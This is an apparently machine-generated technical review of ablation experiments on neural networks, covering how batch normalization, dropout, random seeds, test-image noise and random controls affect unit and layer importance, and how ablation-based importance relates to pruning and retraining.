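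Zhou and colleagues found a matching effect on single classes. They added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and trained it on Places, reaching about the same accuracy as before. In every layer, removing one unit did less damage to the worst-hit class than it did without batch normalization. Part of this difference may be an artifact of how they ablated units. They set weights and biases to zero, which in the network with batch normalization can leave a constant output that does less harm than an output of zero. The CIFAR-10 experiment avoids this problem by fixing the outputs directly.

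*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) applied the reset tests to speech recognition models and found that batch normalization made them less robust to resetting whole layers. One possible reason is that batch normalization stores the mean and variance of the trained layer's outputs. If those values stay in place after a reset, they rescale the new outputs wrongly. Removing one feature map, by contrast, leaves the stored values for the layer's other maps correct.

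The effect of dropout is more limited. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, it protected against ablation only until the fraction of units removed reached about the dropout rate. Networks trained on the true labels were similarly robust at dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. In the AlexNet of Cheney and colleagues, removing 80% of the weights in the first two fully connected layers, which had been trained with dropout, lowered performance by less than 5%. They credit dropout, but they had no AlexNet trained without it for comparison, and the great width of these layers could explain the result equally well.

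Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, switching off a random half of its units during training. This lowered the trained network's accuracy by 2%. Removing any single unit from that layer then reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class much less than it did without dropout, and far fewer of the layer's units matched a recognizable visual concept. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, removing a unit did more damage than before. The network seems to have compensated by concentrating class information there. A layer's sensitivity to ablation can therefore depend on how its neighbor was trained, and two networks with the same architecture and nearly equal accuracy can differ in how sensitive each layer is.

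Stochastic depth, a form of dropout for residual networks, skips whole blocks at random during training. Veit and colleagues repeated their deletions on a network trained this way and found it only slightly more robust than an ordinary one. The improvement was mainly that it depended less on the blocks that shrink the feature maps. The ordinary network could already do without most of the other blocks.

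### Other digit classifiers and newer architectures

In *Ablation of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Vishnusai, Kulakarni and Nag tested whether the 2019 findings hold for other small networks. Hütten and colleagues report that the three ablated several models trained on MNIST and generalized the earlier finding that some units or layers matter far more than others. Digit classifiers are too small and their task too easy to establish where a deep ImageNet network is most fragile.

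Hütten and colleagues compared DETR with two of its successors, Deformable DETR and DINO. In all three, a convolutional network extracts image features, an encoder combines features from different parts of the image, and a decoder uses a set of vectors called queries to locate and name the objects. For each component, they zeroed a random 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of the values, repeating each level 100 times with a new random choice. The 100 repetitions give a reliable average over the random choices, but each architecture is represented mainly by one trained network.

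DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO had different weak points. Removing half of the encoder's attention weights lowered DETR's box accuracy by 39 points, and removing the same share from the attention that connects the decoder to the image lowered it by 26. Damaging the queries reduced it by at most 9 points. In Deformable DETR, damage to the encoder had only about half as much effect, but zeroing just 5% of the query values lowered accuracy by about 6 points. DINO was the most robust of the three. Removing all of its learned content queries slightly improved it, even though they seemed to help early in training.

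Removing 30% of the attention weights from one block at a time affected the detectors differently. In DETR's encoder, box accuracy fell further with each later block damaged, starting from the fourth of six. In Deformable DETR's encoder, only damage to the last block had much effect, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. DINO barely responded to damage in any single block. The late sensitivity in DETR and Deformable DETR isn't directly comparable with the early sensitivity in AlexNet, because even the first encoder block comes after an entire convolutional network.

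Hütten and colleagues attribute the differences to particular design changes, such as a training rule in DINO that links neighboring decoder blocks. That is plausible, but the models differ in several ways. Adding one change at a time to the same base model would separate the effects. Some of the improvements in classification after ablation may also be misleading, because the classification score leaves out predicted boxes that match no real object. If an ablated network fails to locate the hardest objects, its score on the remaining objects can rise even though it is no better at classifying them.

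*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed one component from one layer at a time in two small language models, and most of the largest drops in performance came from early or middle layers.

Recent pruning research suggests that a convolutional network's architecture affects both where the important units are and which measurements predict their importance. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) compares ways of ranking channels for removal. Ranking channels by the size of their weights worked unusually well in VGG-16, and the gain from more elaborate scores depended on the architecture. In a pilot with ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network, the best score based on a channel's local role beat the best score based on its relation to the class labels for all three random seeds. Another pattern from the older networks was weaker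 in ConvNeXt-T, so results that hold across VGG, ResNet and MobileNet may not carry over fully to newer designs.

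## How results differ between random seeds and test samples

Unit numbers don't correspond between networks trained from different random seeds, because the units in a layer have no natural order. Reordering them leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as long as the next layer's weights and any batch normalization parameters are reordered to match. AlexNet's first layer, with 96 units, has about $10^{150}$ possible orders, and the one that training produces depends on the seed. Unit 12 was the most important in the layer of the digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied, but if the network were retrained from another seed, unit 12 would be no more likely to be the most important than any of the layer's other 19 units.

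Experimenters can still compare results that don't depend on how units are numbered. They can compare layer profiles or the distribution of accuracy drops, such as the share of units whose removal lowers accuracy by more than one point. They can also match units that respond alike and compare the damage from removing each, or test whether a rule linking a unit's properties to its effect in one network holds in another. Distributions can be similar even when single units differ. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) found in *Convergent Learning* that average outputs varied widely among the units of one network, but their distribution was almost identical in networks trained from different seeds.

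### Whether the same units reappear

*Model Merging* (2026) describes two ways to match units. One pairs units whose outputs are similar over the same images, while the other compares only their weights. Matching by weights can recover a perfect match when one exists. In *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026), it put every unit back in place after the researchers shuffled a network's units. Two independently trained networks have no original order to restore, so the quality of their best match matters instead.

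Li and colleagues compared units across four versions of AlexNet, whose accuracies on ImageNet were all between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose output correlated most strongly with its own. Many units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Units | Share without a match above 0.5 | Number of units (about) |
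|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since it means that one unit's output accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's. Even so, three quarters of the units in the fifth layer fell below it. Zhou and colleagues found their bed unit in the fifth layer too, although they trained that network on Places instead of ImageNet. A network trained from another seed may well have no close equivalent of such a unit.

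Two networks may represent the same information even when a unit in one has no match in the other. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces where another uses five. If every filter must have its own partner, the sixth is paired with an unrelated filter. In an ablation experiment, removing one face filter might reduce performance less in the network with six.

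Li and colleagues also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, while penalizing the use of many units. Predictions were good with an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty. The networks may have learned different features, or the fitting may just have failed.

#### Matching in VGG and ResNet

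In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla repeated the comparison with newer networks trained on ImageNet. They paired the units of two networks one to one and calculated the correlation between paired units. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth, without the recovery that Li and colleagues saw in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In VGG-19, agreement ranged from 0.80 in the best-matched layer to 0.29 in the worst.

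Kapoor and colleagues tested whether individual units correspond between networks trained from different seeds. They mixed all the units of one network with a random rotation and repeated the matching. In VGG-19, the original units scored 42% to 90% higher than the rotated ones, depending on the layer. In one layer of ResNet50, they scored only 2.6% higher. Networks trained from different seeds therefore tend to encode information in similar units, but this tendency is weak in some layers.

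Agreement between networks also depends on the test images. Kapoor and colleagues used 17 sets of images that differed from the training data. Early layers still agreed closely, but deeper layers diverged more as the images became more unusual. Two networks with similar ablation results on ordinary photographs could therefore differ on sketches or distorted images.

#### The same features in different combinations

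Units may fail to match because networks distribute the same features differently. Suppose a unit in one network responds equally to beds and waterfalls, while a unit in another responds equally to beds and snow. If the three features are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the units is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt2} = 0.5.$$

Removing either unit might lower accuracy on bedrooms, but the other classes that lose accuracy would differ. Comparing the ablations would show that the two networks depend on their units in different ways, even though both detect beds, waterfalls and snow.

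Longon, Klindt and Khosla tested this explanation in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025). They first trained pairs of tiny networks to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For the features that both networks in a pair had learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5, so the two seeds had arranged the same features differently.

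They then trained two ResNet50s on ImageNet and used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger number of rarely active features. These features matched better across the two networks than the units did in a deep layer, but worse in an intermediate layer. Longon and colleagues attribute the better match to mixed features and the worse match to errors that the autoencoders introduce. They acknowledge that the autoencoders might instead have created the agreement, since nobody knows the true features of a ResNet50.

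Neurons in language models also match poorly across networks. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites an experiment on five GPT-2 models in which only 1–5% of neurons met the threshold for recurring in all five. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance For Neural Representational Comparison With Partial Unit Correspondence* describes a newer method that leaves some units unmatched and ranks units by how well they agree across networks. An experimenter could use this ranking to ablate the best- and worst-matched units separately and compare the damage. Li and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in 2015, asking how removing the rare, poorly matched filters would affect performance.

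### Twenty, 200 and five networks

Meyes and colleagues compared 20 digit classifiers without matching any units. In each network, they removed the 20 first-layer units one at a time and calculated the standard deviation of the 20 accuracy drops for each digit. A large standard deviation means a digit depends heavily on some units and hardly at all on others. On average, the standard deviation was larger for ones and fours than for twos. But individual networks often departed from the average, and Meyes and colleagues call the pattern "rather unique to each network".

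MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, so the choice of images probably explains little of this variation. However, the networks were fully connected and very narrow, and a wide convolutional network might distribute its classes more evenly. The tendency for units with a larger weight change to matter more was more consistent, appearing in all 20 networks by Spearman's correlation and in 18 by Pearson's.

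In the largest comparison, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10. They measured the area under each network's cumulative ablation curve, which doesn't require matching units between networks because units are removed in random order. The five networks that generalized best kept their accuracy through more removals than the five that generalized worst.

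Comparing these networks doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because they differed in learning rate as well as in starting weights and data order. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate to make the networks generalize differently, and it may account for some or most of the spread. The networks also formed separate clusters in robustness instead of a smooth range, so an average across the clusters may describe none of the networks well.

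A related experiment used 192 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Across all 192, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, as comparing the two networks with the same settings would.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a rule learned on some networks works on others. They trained five AlexNets on Places from different starting weights. Using the 768 fifth-layer units of three of these networks, they fit a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's properties, which class would lose the most accuracy if they removed that unit. They then tested the classifier on the 512 units of the other two networks.

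The classifier predicted the correct class out of 365 for 38.1% of units using class selectivity, 38.3% using the correlation between a unit's output and each class's predicted probability, and 38.7% using the match to visual concepts. Averaging the three predictions gave 39.1%. The highest and lowest results differ by five units out of 512, well within sampling error, so they don't show that any of these properties predicts better than the others.

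But 38% is far above the 0.3% expected from random guessing, so part of the relation between a unit's properties and its effect carries over to new seeds. The task was also harder than the score suggests, because the classifier had only about two training units per class and could hardly learn to predict a class that was never the most damaged in the three training networks. Because of noise in the test images, the class with the largest measured drop also isn't always the one that depends most on the unit.

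The VGG-19 layer profile comes from one trained network, so it lacks comparable support. The bands around the curves that Meyes and colleagues plotted show how much the damage varied with the group of filters removed, not with the seed. The five "instances" in their recovery experiment were copies of the same pretrained network with different filters removed.

Testing even one more network would help show whether two of the 16 convolutional layers stand out only because of accidents of training. If so, and if every pair of layers were equally likely to stand out, the same two would do so again with a probability of 1 in 120. A repeat would therefore make such an accident unlikely, although an artifact of the ablation method could also produce one.

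### Separating the sources of variation

The training seed, the choice of removed units and the test images can each change a layer profile. A simple model separates their effects. Let $D_{lsr}$ be the overall accuracy drop after removal $r$ in layer $l$ of the network trained from seed $s$. Then

$$D_{lsr} = m + a_l + b_s + c_{ls} + e_{lsr}.$$

Here $m$ is the average drop, $a_l$ is how much more sensitive layer $l$ is than the average layer across many seeds, and $b_s$ is how much more fragile network $s$ is in all its layers. The interaction $c_{ls}$ is the extra sensitivity of layer $l$ in network $s$ alone. The noise $e_{lsr}$ comes from which units the experimenter removed and which images were in the test set.

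With one network, an experimenter can only estimate the sum $a_l + c_{ls}$. A peak at layer 15 might reflect the architecture or only that network's particular weights. More removals and more images make the estimate of the sum more precise but can't separate the two terms.

Now suppose the experimenter compares the average drops in two layers, using $S$ networks, $R$ random removals per layer in each network, and $n$ test images. The overall fragility $b_s$ cancels because both layers are in the same networks. The variance of the measured difference is roughly

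$$\frac{2}{S}\left(\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}\right) + \frac{v}{n},$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the interaction, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between removals, and $v$ is the variance that a single image contributes. The last term contains neither $S$ nor $R$ because all the measurements usually use the same images. The formula assumes the worst case, in which an image that makes one layer look more important does so in every network.

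The table uses made-up values of 3 points for $\sigma_c$ and 4 points for $\sigma_r$. It sets $v$ to 2,000 squared points, its value when ablating the two layers gives different results on 20% of images and neither layer is favored overall.

| Networks | Removals per layer in each network | Test images | Standard deviation of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50,000 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4.2 |
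| 1 | 100 | 500,000 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 50,000 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 50,000 | 1.1 |

With only one network, using a hundred times more removals or ten times more images barely reduces the uncertainty. Dividing the same 100 removals among five networks cuts it by more than half. In the first row, an error bar based only on variation across removals and images would be 0.6 points, about a seventh of the true uncertainty about the architecture.

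The error bar of 0.6 points is right for a claim about which layer matters most in one particular network, which doesn't require other seeds, while a claim about VGG-19 in general requires several networks trained from different seeds.

Experiments with several networks should also keep these sources of variation separate in their error bars. When Morcos and colleagues compared the five best and five worst networks, their error bars combined the variation between the five networks in each group with the variation between ten removal orders per network. A reader can't tell from such a bar whether the networks differed or only the orders did. Averaging the ten orders within each network first, then calculating the standard deviation across networks, would largely isolate the differences between networks.

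#### A case where the seed changes the layer

Which layers matter can depend heavily on the seed, at least in small language models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained an eight-layer model six times on short stories and a task that required recalling a code word from earlier in the text. Xu then searched for the attention heads that performed the recall. In one network, they were four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy on the task from 84% to 15%, while accuracy was 85% after removing four other heads from that layer instead. In the other five networks, the method pointed to heads in the last three layers.

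So a layer profile from any one of these networks could have been badly misleading about the others. We can't tell from this result how large the interaction is in convolutional networks, where early layers are more similar across seeds.

Heads can be reordered just like other units, so two heads with the same number in different networks have no special relation. Xu nevertheless matched heads by number in one comparison, removing from a second network the first-layer heads with the same numbers as the four important ones in the first network. Accuracy fell from 53% to 25%, and Xu concluded that both networks use these heads. But the heads removed as a random control in the second network came from its last two layers, so any four heads from its first layer might have done just as much damage. Removing several random sets from that layer would show whether they do.

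#### A case where the images matter more

The choice of test images sometimes causes more uncertainty than the seed. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared convolutional networks with human brain activity, using five seeds per training method. For a brain area involved in recognizing objects, scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 between seeds. The choice of images caused much more uncertainty. The estimated difference between untrained and ordinarily trained networks ranged from −0.014 to 0.004, so the comparison remained unresolved.

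The same thing can happen with ablation scores that rely on few images, such as scores for single classes, though this experiment did not involve ablation.

### Noise in the maximum class accuracy drop

An ablated network produces the same outputs each time it processes the same images. The noise in its class scores comes from the sample of test images, since another sample from the same classes would give slightly different drops in score.

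Suppose removing a unit has no systematic effect on any class. It still changes some borderline answers, turning about as many wrong answers into right ones as the reverse. If $k$ answers change in a class with $n$ images, the standard deviation of the class accuracy drop is

$$100\cdot\frac{\sqrt{k}}{n}$$

percentage points. With 200 images per class and 10 changed answers, this is 1.6 points, which is small. But the maximum class accuracy drop takes the largest of 365 such values, and the largest of 365 random values usually lies about three standard deviations above the average. The unit would thus have an expected maximum drop of about 4.7 points even though no class depends on it.

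The problem is worse on ImageNet, which has fewer test images per class and more classes. The table compares the Places test set with two ImageNet cases, one with the same share of changed answers and one with the same number. The number of changed answers is assumed to vary randomly from class to class around the average.

| Images per class | Classes | Changed answers per class | Standard deviation of a class drop (points) | Expected maximum drop (points) |
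|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 365 | 10 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.2 | About 11 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | About 21 |

A maximum drop of 10 points can therefore mean different things on Places and ImageNet. On Places, noise alone would produce it only if removing the unit changed about 46 of the 200 answers in a typical class, which seems unlikely for a unit whose removal barely affects overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found drops above 10 points for more than half of AlexNet's fifth-layer units. These drops are probably mostly real, and those for youth hostels and waterfalls are certainly too large to be noise. On ImageNet, noise alone would produce a maximum drop of about 10 points if removing a unit changed one answer in 20.

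Experimenters can estimate the noise from their own results by counting the answers that changed in each direction. If 14 images in a class become wrong and 4 become right, the net loss is 10 images. If each of those 18 changes were equally likely to go either way, the net change would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2 images, so the loss is 2.4 standard deviations. That would be fairly good evidence of a real effect in a class chosen in advance, but a loss of that size is unremarkable for the worst of 365 classes.

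#### Two ways to correct for it

Zhou and colleagues removed random directions as well as units, which provides a baseline for this noise. The maximum damage from removing a random direction is also the largest of 365 noisy values on the same images, so it is exaggerated in a similar way. The extra damage from removing a unit rather than a random direction is therefore better evidence than the size of the damage alone. The correction isn't exact, because removing a unit may change more answers than removing a random direction, which would make the unit's maximum noisier.

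The experimenter can remove the exaggeration by finding the worst-hit class on one half of the images and measuring that class's drop on the other half. For a unit with no systematic effect, the expected drop in the second half is zero instead of 4.7 points. Bau and colleagues also used separate images to choose and to measure when they ranked units.

However, splitting the images leaves fewer in each half. With 100 images per class and 5 changed answers, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. Experimenters can swap the two halves and average the results to use all the images. In comparisons across seeds, if noise often determines the worst-hit class, two well-matched units in different networks will seem to matter most for different classes even when they do the same thing.

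### How many random controls and seeds to use

Results from a random control also vary, and a single random sample can be very unusual. To check whether particular attention heads enable a language model to continue repeated patterns, Xu compared removing those heads with removing random heads from the same layers. Xu first used one random set per model, then repeated the control with eight more.

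| Model | Accuracy with all heads | After removing the first random set | Average for eight more sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

In Pythia 1B, removing the first random set of heads raised accuracy almost ninefold, and all eight later sets gave lower accuracy. An experimenter who tested only the first set might have concluded that random heads in these layers strongly suppress the behavior. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the increase but found no consistent one.

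Xu recommends at least five random sets when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one set adequate when the effect is small. Relying on one set is risky because it doesn't show how much the sets vary. In Pythia 1B, one set might have left accuracy near 4% by chance, and the experimenter would have had no reason to test another.

Five random sets are also too few to support a strong claim that the chosen units matter more than random ones. If the chosen units were no different from the random sets, removing them would still do the most damage of the six groups one time in six. With 19 random sets, this would happen one time in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The extra sets take little compute in an image classifier, since each requires only another pass through the test images.

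Adding seeds takes far more compute than adding test samples because each seed requires training a new network. Three to five networks can show whether a layer profile or a rule recurs, but they give only a rough estimate of how much it varies. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation between seeds could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured with five networks. With 20 networks, the number used by Meyes and colleagues and by Leavitt and Morcos, the range narrows to 0.8 to 1.5 times.

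## Whether the measured importance survives retraining

Pruning is a practical test of ablation scores. If a small drop in performance after ablation means that a network can do without a filter, then pruning the filters with the smallest drops should produce better networks after retraining than pruning other filters would. Researchers disagree on whether it does, partly because they use the word "importance" for two different quantities.

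Let $L$ be the loss of a trained network and $L_{-u}$ its loss just after the removal of unit $u$. Let $L^{*}$ and $L^{*}_{-u}$ be the losses of the same two networks after equal amounts of further training. Then

$$\text{importance}(u) = L_{-u} - L, \qquad \text{irreplaceability}(u) = L^{*}_{-u} - L^{*}.$$

Ablation measures how much a trained network depends on a unit, but not how easily retraining can make up for its loss. For example, if the next layer needs both of two identical units, removing one does great damage, but a little training can undo it. Most of the filters that Meyes and colleagues removed from VGG-19 before recovery training seem to have been important but easy to replace.

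### The oracle ranking

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) set each feature map to zero in turn and recorded the change in loss on the training images. They treat the resulting oracle ranking as the best possible guide to which single map to remove next. Finding the best group of maps to remove is infeasible because the 4,224 feature maps of VGG-16 form $2^{4224}$ possible groups.

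They computed the oracle for a VGG-16 that they had adapted to recognize 200 species of birds. Removing a map often barely changed the loss, but a few removals raised it sharply and some lowered it slightly. The typical map mattered less in deeper layers, which is unsurprising because they removed one map at a time and the layers widen with depth. But every layer had maps near both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

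The oracle can use either the signed change in loss or its absolute size. Molchanov and colleagues found that the absolute version preserved more accuracy as they removed maps without retraining. They had expected the signed version to work better, because it first removes the maps that harm the network, but removals that each lowered the loss slightly made the network unstable when combined. They therefore used absolute changes, so a map can have a high oracle score either because it helps the network or because it harms it.

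An oracle ranking also goes out of date as filters are removed, because filters interact. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Approximated Oracle Filter Pruning for Destructive CNN Width Optimization*, removed filters one by one from the first layer of an AlexNet without retraining. Accuracy fell less when they rescored the remaining filters after each removal than when they relied on the initial scores. Using 100,000 images per score instead of 10,000 made little difference. But halving a layer of 512 filters with rescoring after each removal takes 98,432 ablations, or nearly a billion passes through the network at 10,000 images each.

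### Estimating the damage from a slope

Because of this cost, pruning researchers look for cheaper scores that give a similar ranking. The best known estimates the damage from the slope of the loss. Let $h$ be one output of a filter, $C(h)$ the loss as a function of that output, and $g$ the slope of the loss at the current value of $h$. Taylor's theorem gives the loss when the output is zero:

$$C(0) = C(h) - g\,h + \tfrac12\,C''(\xi)\,h^2,$$

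where $C''$ is the curvature and $\xi$ is some value between 0 and $h$. Dropping the last term leaves the first-order estimate

$$C(0) - C(h) \approx -g\,h.$$

For a feature map with $M$ positions, Molchanov and colleagues average the products over the map and take the absolute value:

$$\text{score} = \left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m h_m\right|.$$

They then average this score over images. Training already calculates the slopes, so one run through the images scores every filter at once.

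Taking the absolute value separately for each image matters because, in a network that has finished training, the signed products average out to about zero over the training images. If making a filter's output larger or smaller lowered the average loss, training would already have made that change. The plain first-order estimate would therefore be near zero for every filter. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but the score then reflects how much a filter's effect varies between images rather than the change in average loss.

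The first-order estimate fails when the loss is strongly curved. For a classifier with two classes, the standard loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. If a unit contributes $c$ to $m$, removing it changes $m$ to $m-c$, and the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is $c/(1+e^{m})$. The table compares two made-up units, each on one image.

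| Unit | Lead with the unit | Unit's contribution | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 0.02 | 2.12 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The estimate ranks unit B far above unit A, even though removing A makes the network misclassify the image and removing B doesn't. The loss is almost flat at a lead of 6 and becomes steep only as the lead shrinks, so an estimate based on the slope at 6 misses the steep part. Including the curvature at the starting point raises the estimate for A only to 0.10, about a twentieth of the true value.

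### How closely cheaper scores match the oracle

Molchanov and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare several scores with the oracle. To rank filters across layers, they also tried dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer.

| Network and images | Comparison | Weight size | Mean activation | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | Within layers | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
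| VGG-16, birds | Across layers | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| VGG-16, birds | Across layers, normalized | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Within layers | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Across layers | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Across layers, normalized | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.73 means that the Taylor score and the oracle put two filters in the same order in about 77% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.27, the order matches in about 59% of pairs. The Taylor score's correlation also depends on the layer. In the bird classifier, it was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last convolutional layer.

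Weight size did poorly on the bird classifier but matched the Taylor score within the layers of the ImageNet network. One plausible reason is that the bird classifier started from a network trained on ImageNet. Brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate barely changes the size of a filter's weights, but it can change which filters matter.

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues improved the score by using the squared slope of the loss with respect to each feature map's gate, the multiplier that removes the map when set to 0. They defined the oracle as the squared change in loss. The table gives rank correlations with the oracle for three ImageNet networks, including DenseNet-201, whose layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers.

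| Network | Comparison | Weight size | 2016 Taylor score | 2019 Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Within layers | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-101 | Across layers | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalization | Within layers | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalization | Across layers | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | Within layers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
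| DenseNet-201 | Across layers | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

The gate has to come after batch normalization. In the first convolution of the residual blocks of a ResNet-18, moving it before the normalization lowered the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275, probably because batch normalization during training cancels any rescaling of its input. Scaling the map down slightly then changes nothing, so the slope is near zero even if removing the map entirely would do great damage.

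Molchanov and colleagues also checked whether the oracle depends on the choice of images, and found a correlation of 95.67% between an oracle computed on training images and one computed on test images. The ranking by overall loss is therefore a stable property of the trained network. This result doesn't extend to the damage to single classes, which is measured on far fewer images, or to networks trained from other seeds.

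### Agreement with the oracle during training

All of these correlations concern importance before retraining, and even that can be hard to estimate at the end of training. In *RePr*, Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018) proposed a training method that drops some filters, trains the rest, then brings the dropped filters back with new weights. In one experiment, they used a three-layer network with 32 filters per layer, small enough to ablate every filter. Early in training, the Taylor score agreed with the oracle about as well as Molchanov and colleagues had reported, but the agreement became much weaker as the network converged.

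Prakash and colleagues explain that a filter that has converged on a useful feature has a small slope, so its Taylor score is low even though the filter is important to the network. Unit A is an example. But convergence can't be the whole explanation, because the bird classifier's training loss was only 0.0046 and its Taylor scores still correlated at 0.73 with the oracle. The oracles also differed, since Prakash and colleagues used accuracy on held-out images, while the bird oracle used the training loss.

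RePr also argues that the oracle may be the wrong target when training continues. A filter may add little accuracy now but detect a feature that no combination of the other filters can, and further training may not find that feature again. RePr therefore drops the filters whose weights overlap most with those of other filters in the same layer. With this ranking, it raised the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.1% to 76.4%.

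The gain shows that the method helps training, but not that the oracle often discards unique filters. Prakash and colleagues themselves found that, once the network began to converge, the filters with the lowest oracle scores overlapped most.

### Damage before retraining and accuracy after it

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, compared scores by the accuracy of the retrained network. They pruned a VGG-16 with an ImageNet accuracy of 69% from the last convolutional layer to the first, and retrained it for one epoch after each layer.

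| Filters removed by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Lowest mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Smallest L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Smallest slope of the loss | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Choosing filters at random worked about as well as choosing them by activation and better than choosing them by slope. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the network's ability to adapt, not to the quality of the score. That is mostly convincing, although the L1 norm beat random choice by about 2 points at every level. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) likewise found that simple scores based on weight size perform as well as other criteria. Both results show how well networks can replace groups of filters, but not that the removed filters were unimportant beforehand.

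Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, directly tested the link between a network's training loss after pruning and its test accuracy after retraining. A later version of the paper draws on about 37,000 trained models. In the large convolutional networks, they removed a random half of the filters from each layer they pruned. They pruned every convolutional layer of a VGG19 but only the first layer of each residual block in two ResNets. They did this for many random choices of filters, each time measuring the training loss, retraining the network and then measuring its test accuracy.

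They measured the relation with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. If less damage before retraining led to a better network afterwards, the correlation between loss before retraining and final accuracy would be clearly negative.

| Network | Images | Kendall's correlation | Anomaly ratio |
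|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

Oracle pruning chooses the pruned network with the lowest loss before retraining. The anomaly ratio is the share of all sampled networks that beat this one after retraining. A ratio of 71.2% means a random choice would have given a better network 71% of the time.

The ratios are weaker evidence than the correlations because each depends on the final rank of a single network. If the loss before retraining were unrelated to final accuracy, every rank would be equally likely, and a ratio of 71.2% or more would occur 29% of the time. The VGG19 result is therefore not evidence that oracle pruning does worse than chance, nor is the 25.3% for ResNet56 evidence that it does better.

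#### Networks that had already collapsed

The near-zero correlations probably arose because Feng and colleagues removed so much of each network. After pruning, ten versions of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had losses between 6.98 and 7.07 on ImageNet. Assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.91, so all ten were slightly worse than a network that ignores the image. After 300 epochs of retraining, they reached accuracies between 74.1% and 76.3%. Small differences in loss among collapsed networks could hardly predict which would recover best. The convolutional networks may have collapsed too, since Inception-v3 fails after losing a tenth of its filters at random.

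Results for LeNet5-Mini, a digit classifier with ten filters per convolutional layer, support this explanation. Feng and colleagues could test every possible choice of filters within a layer.

| Share of the layer removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

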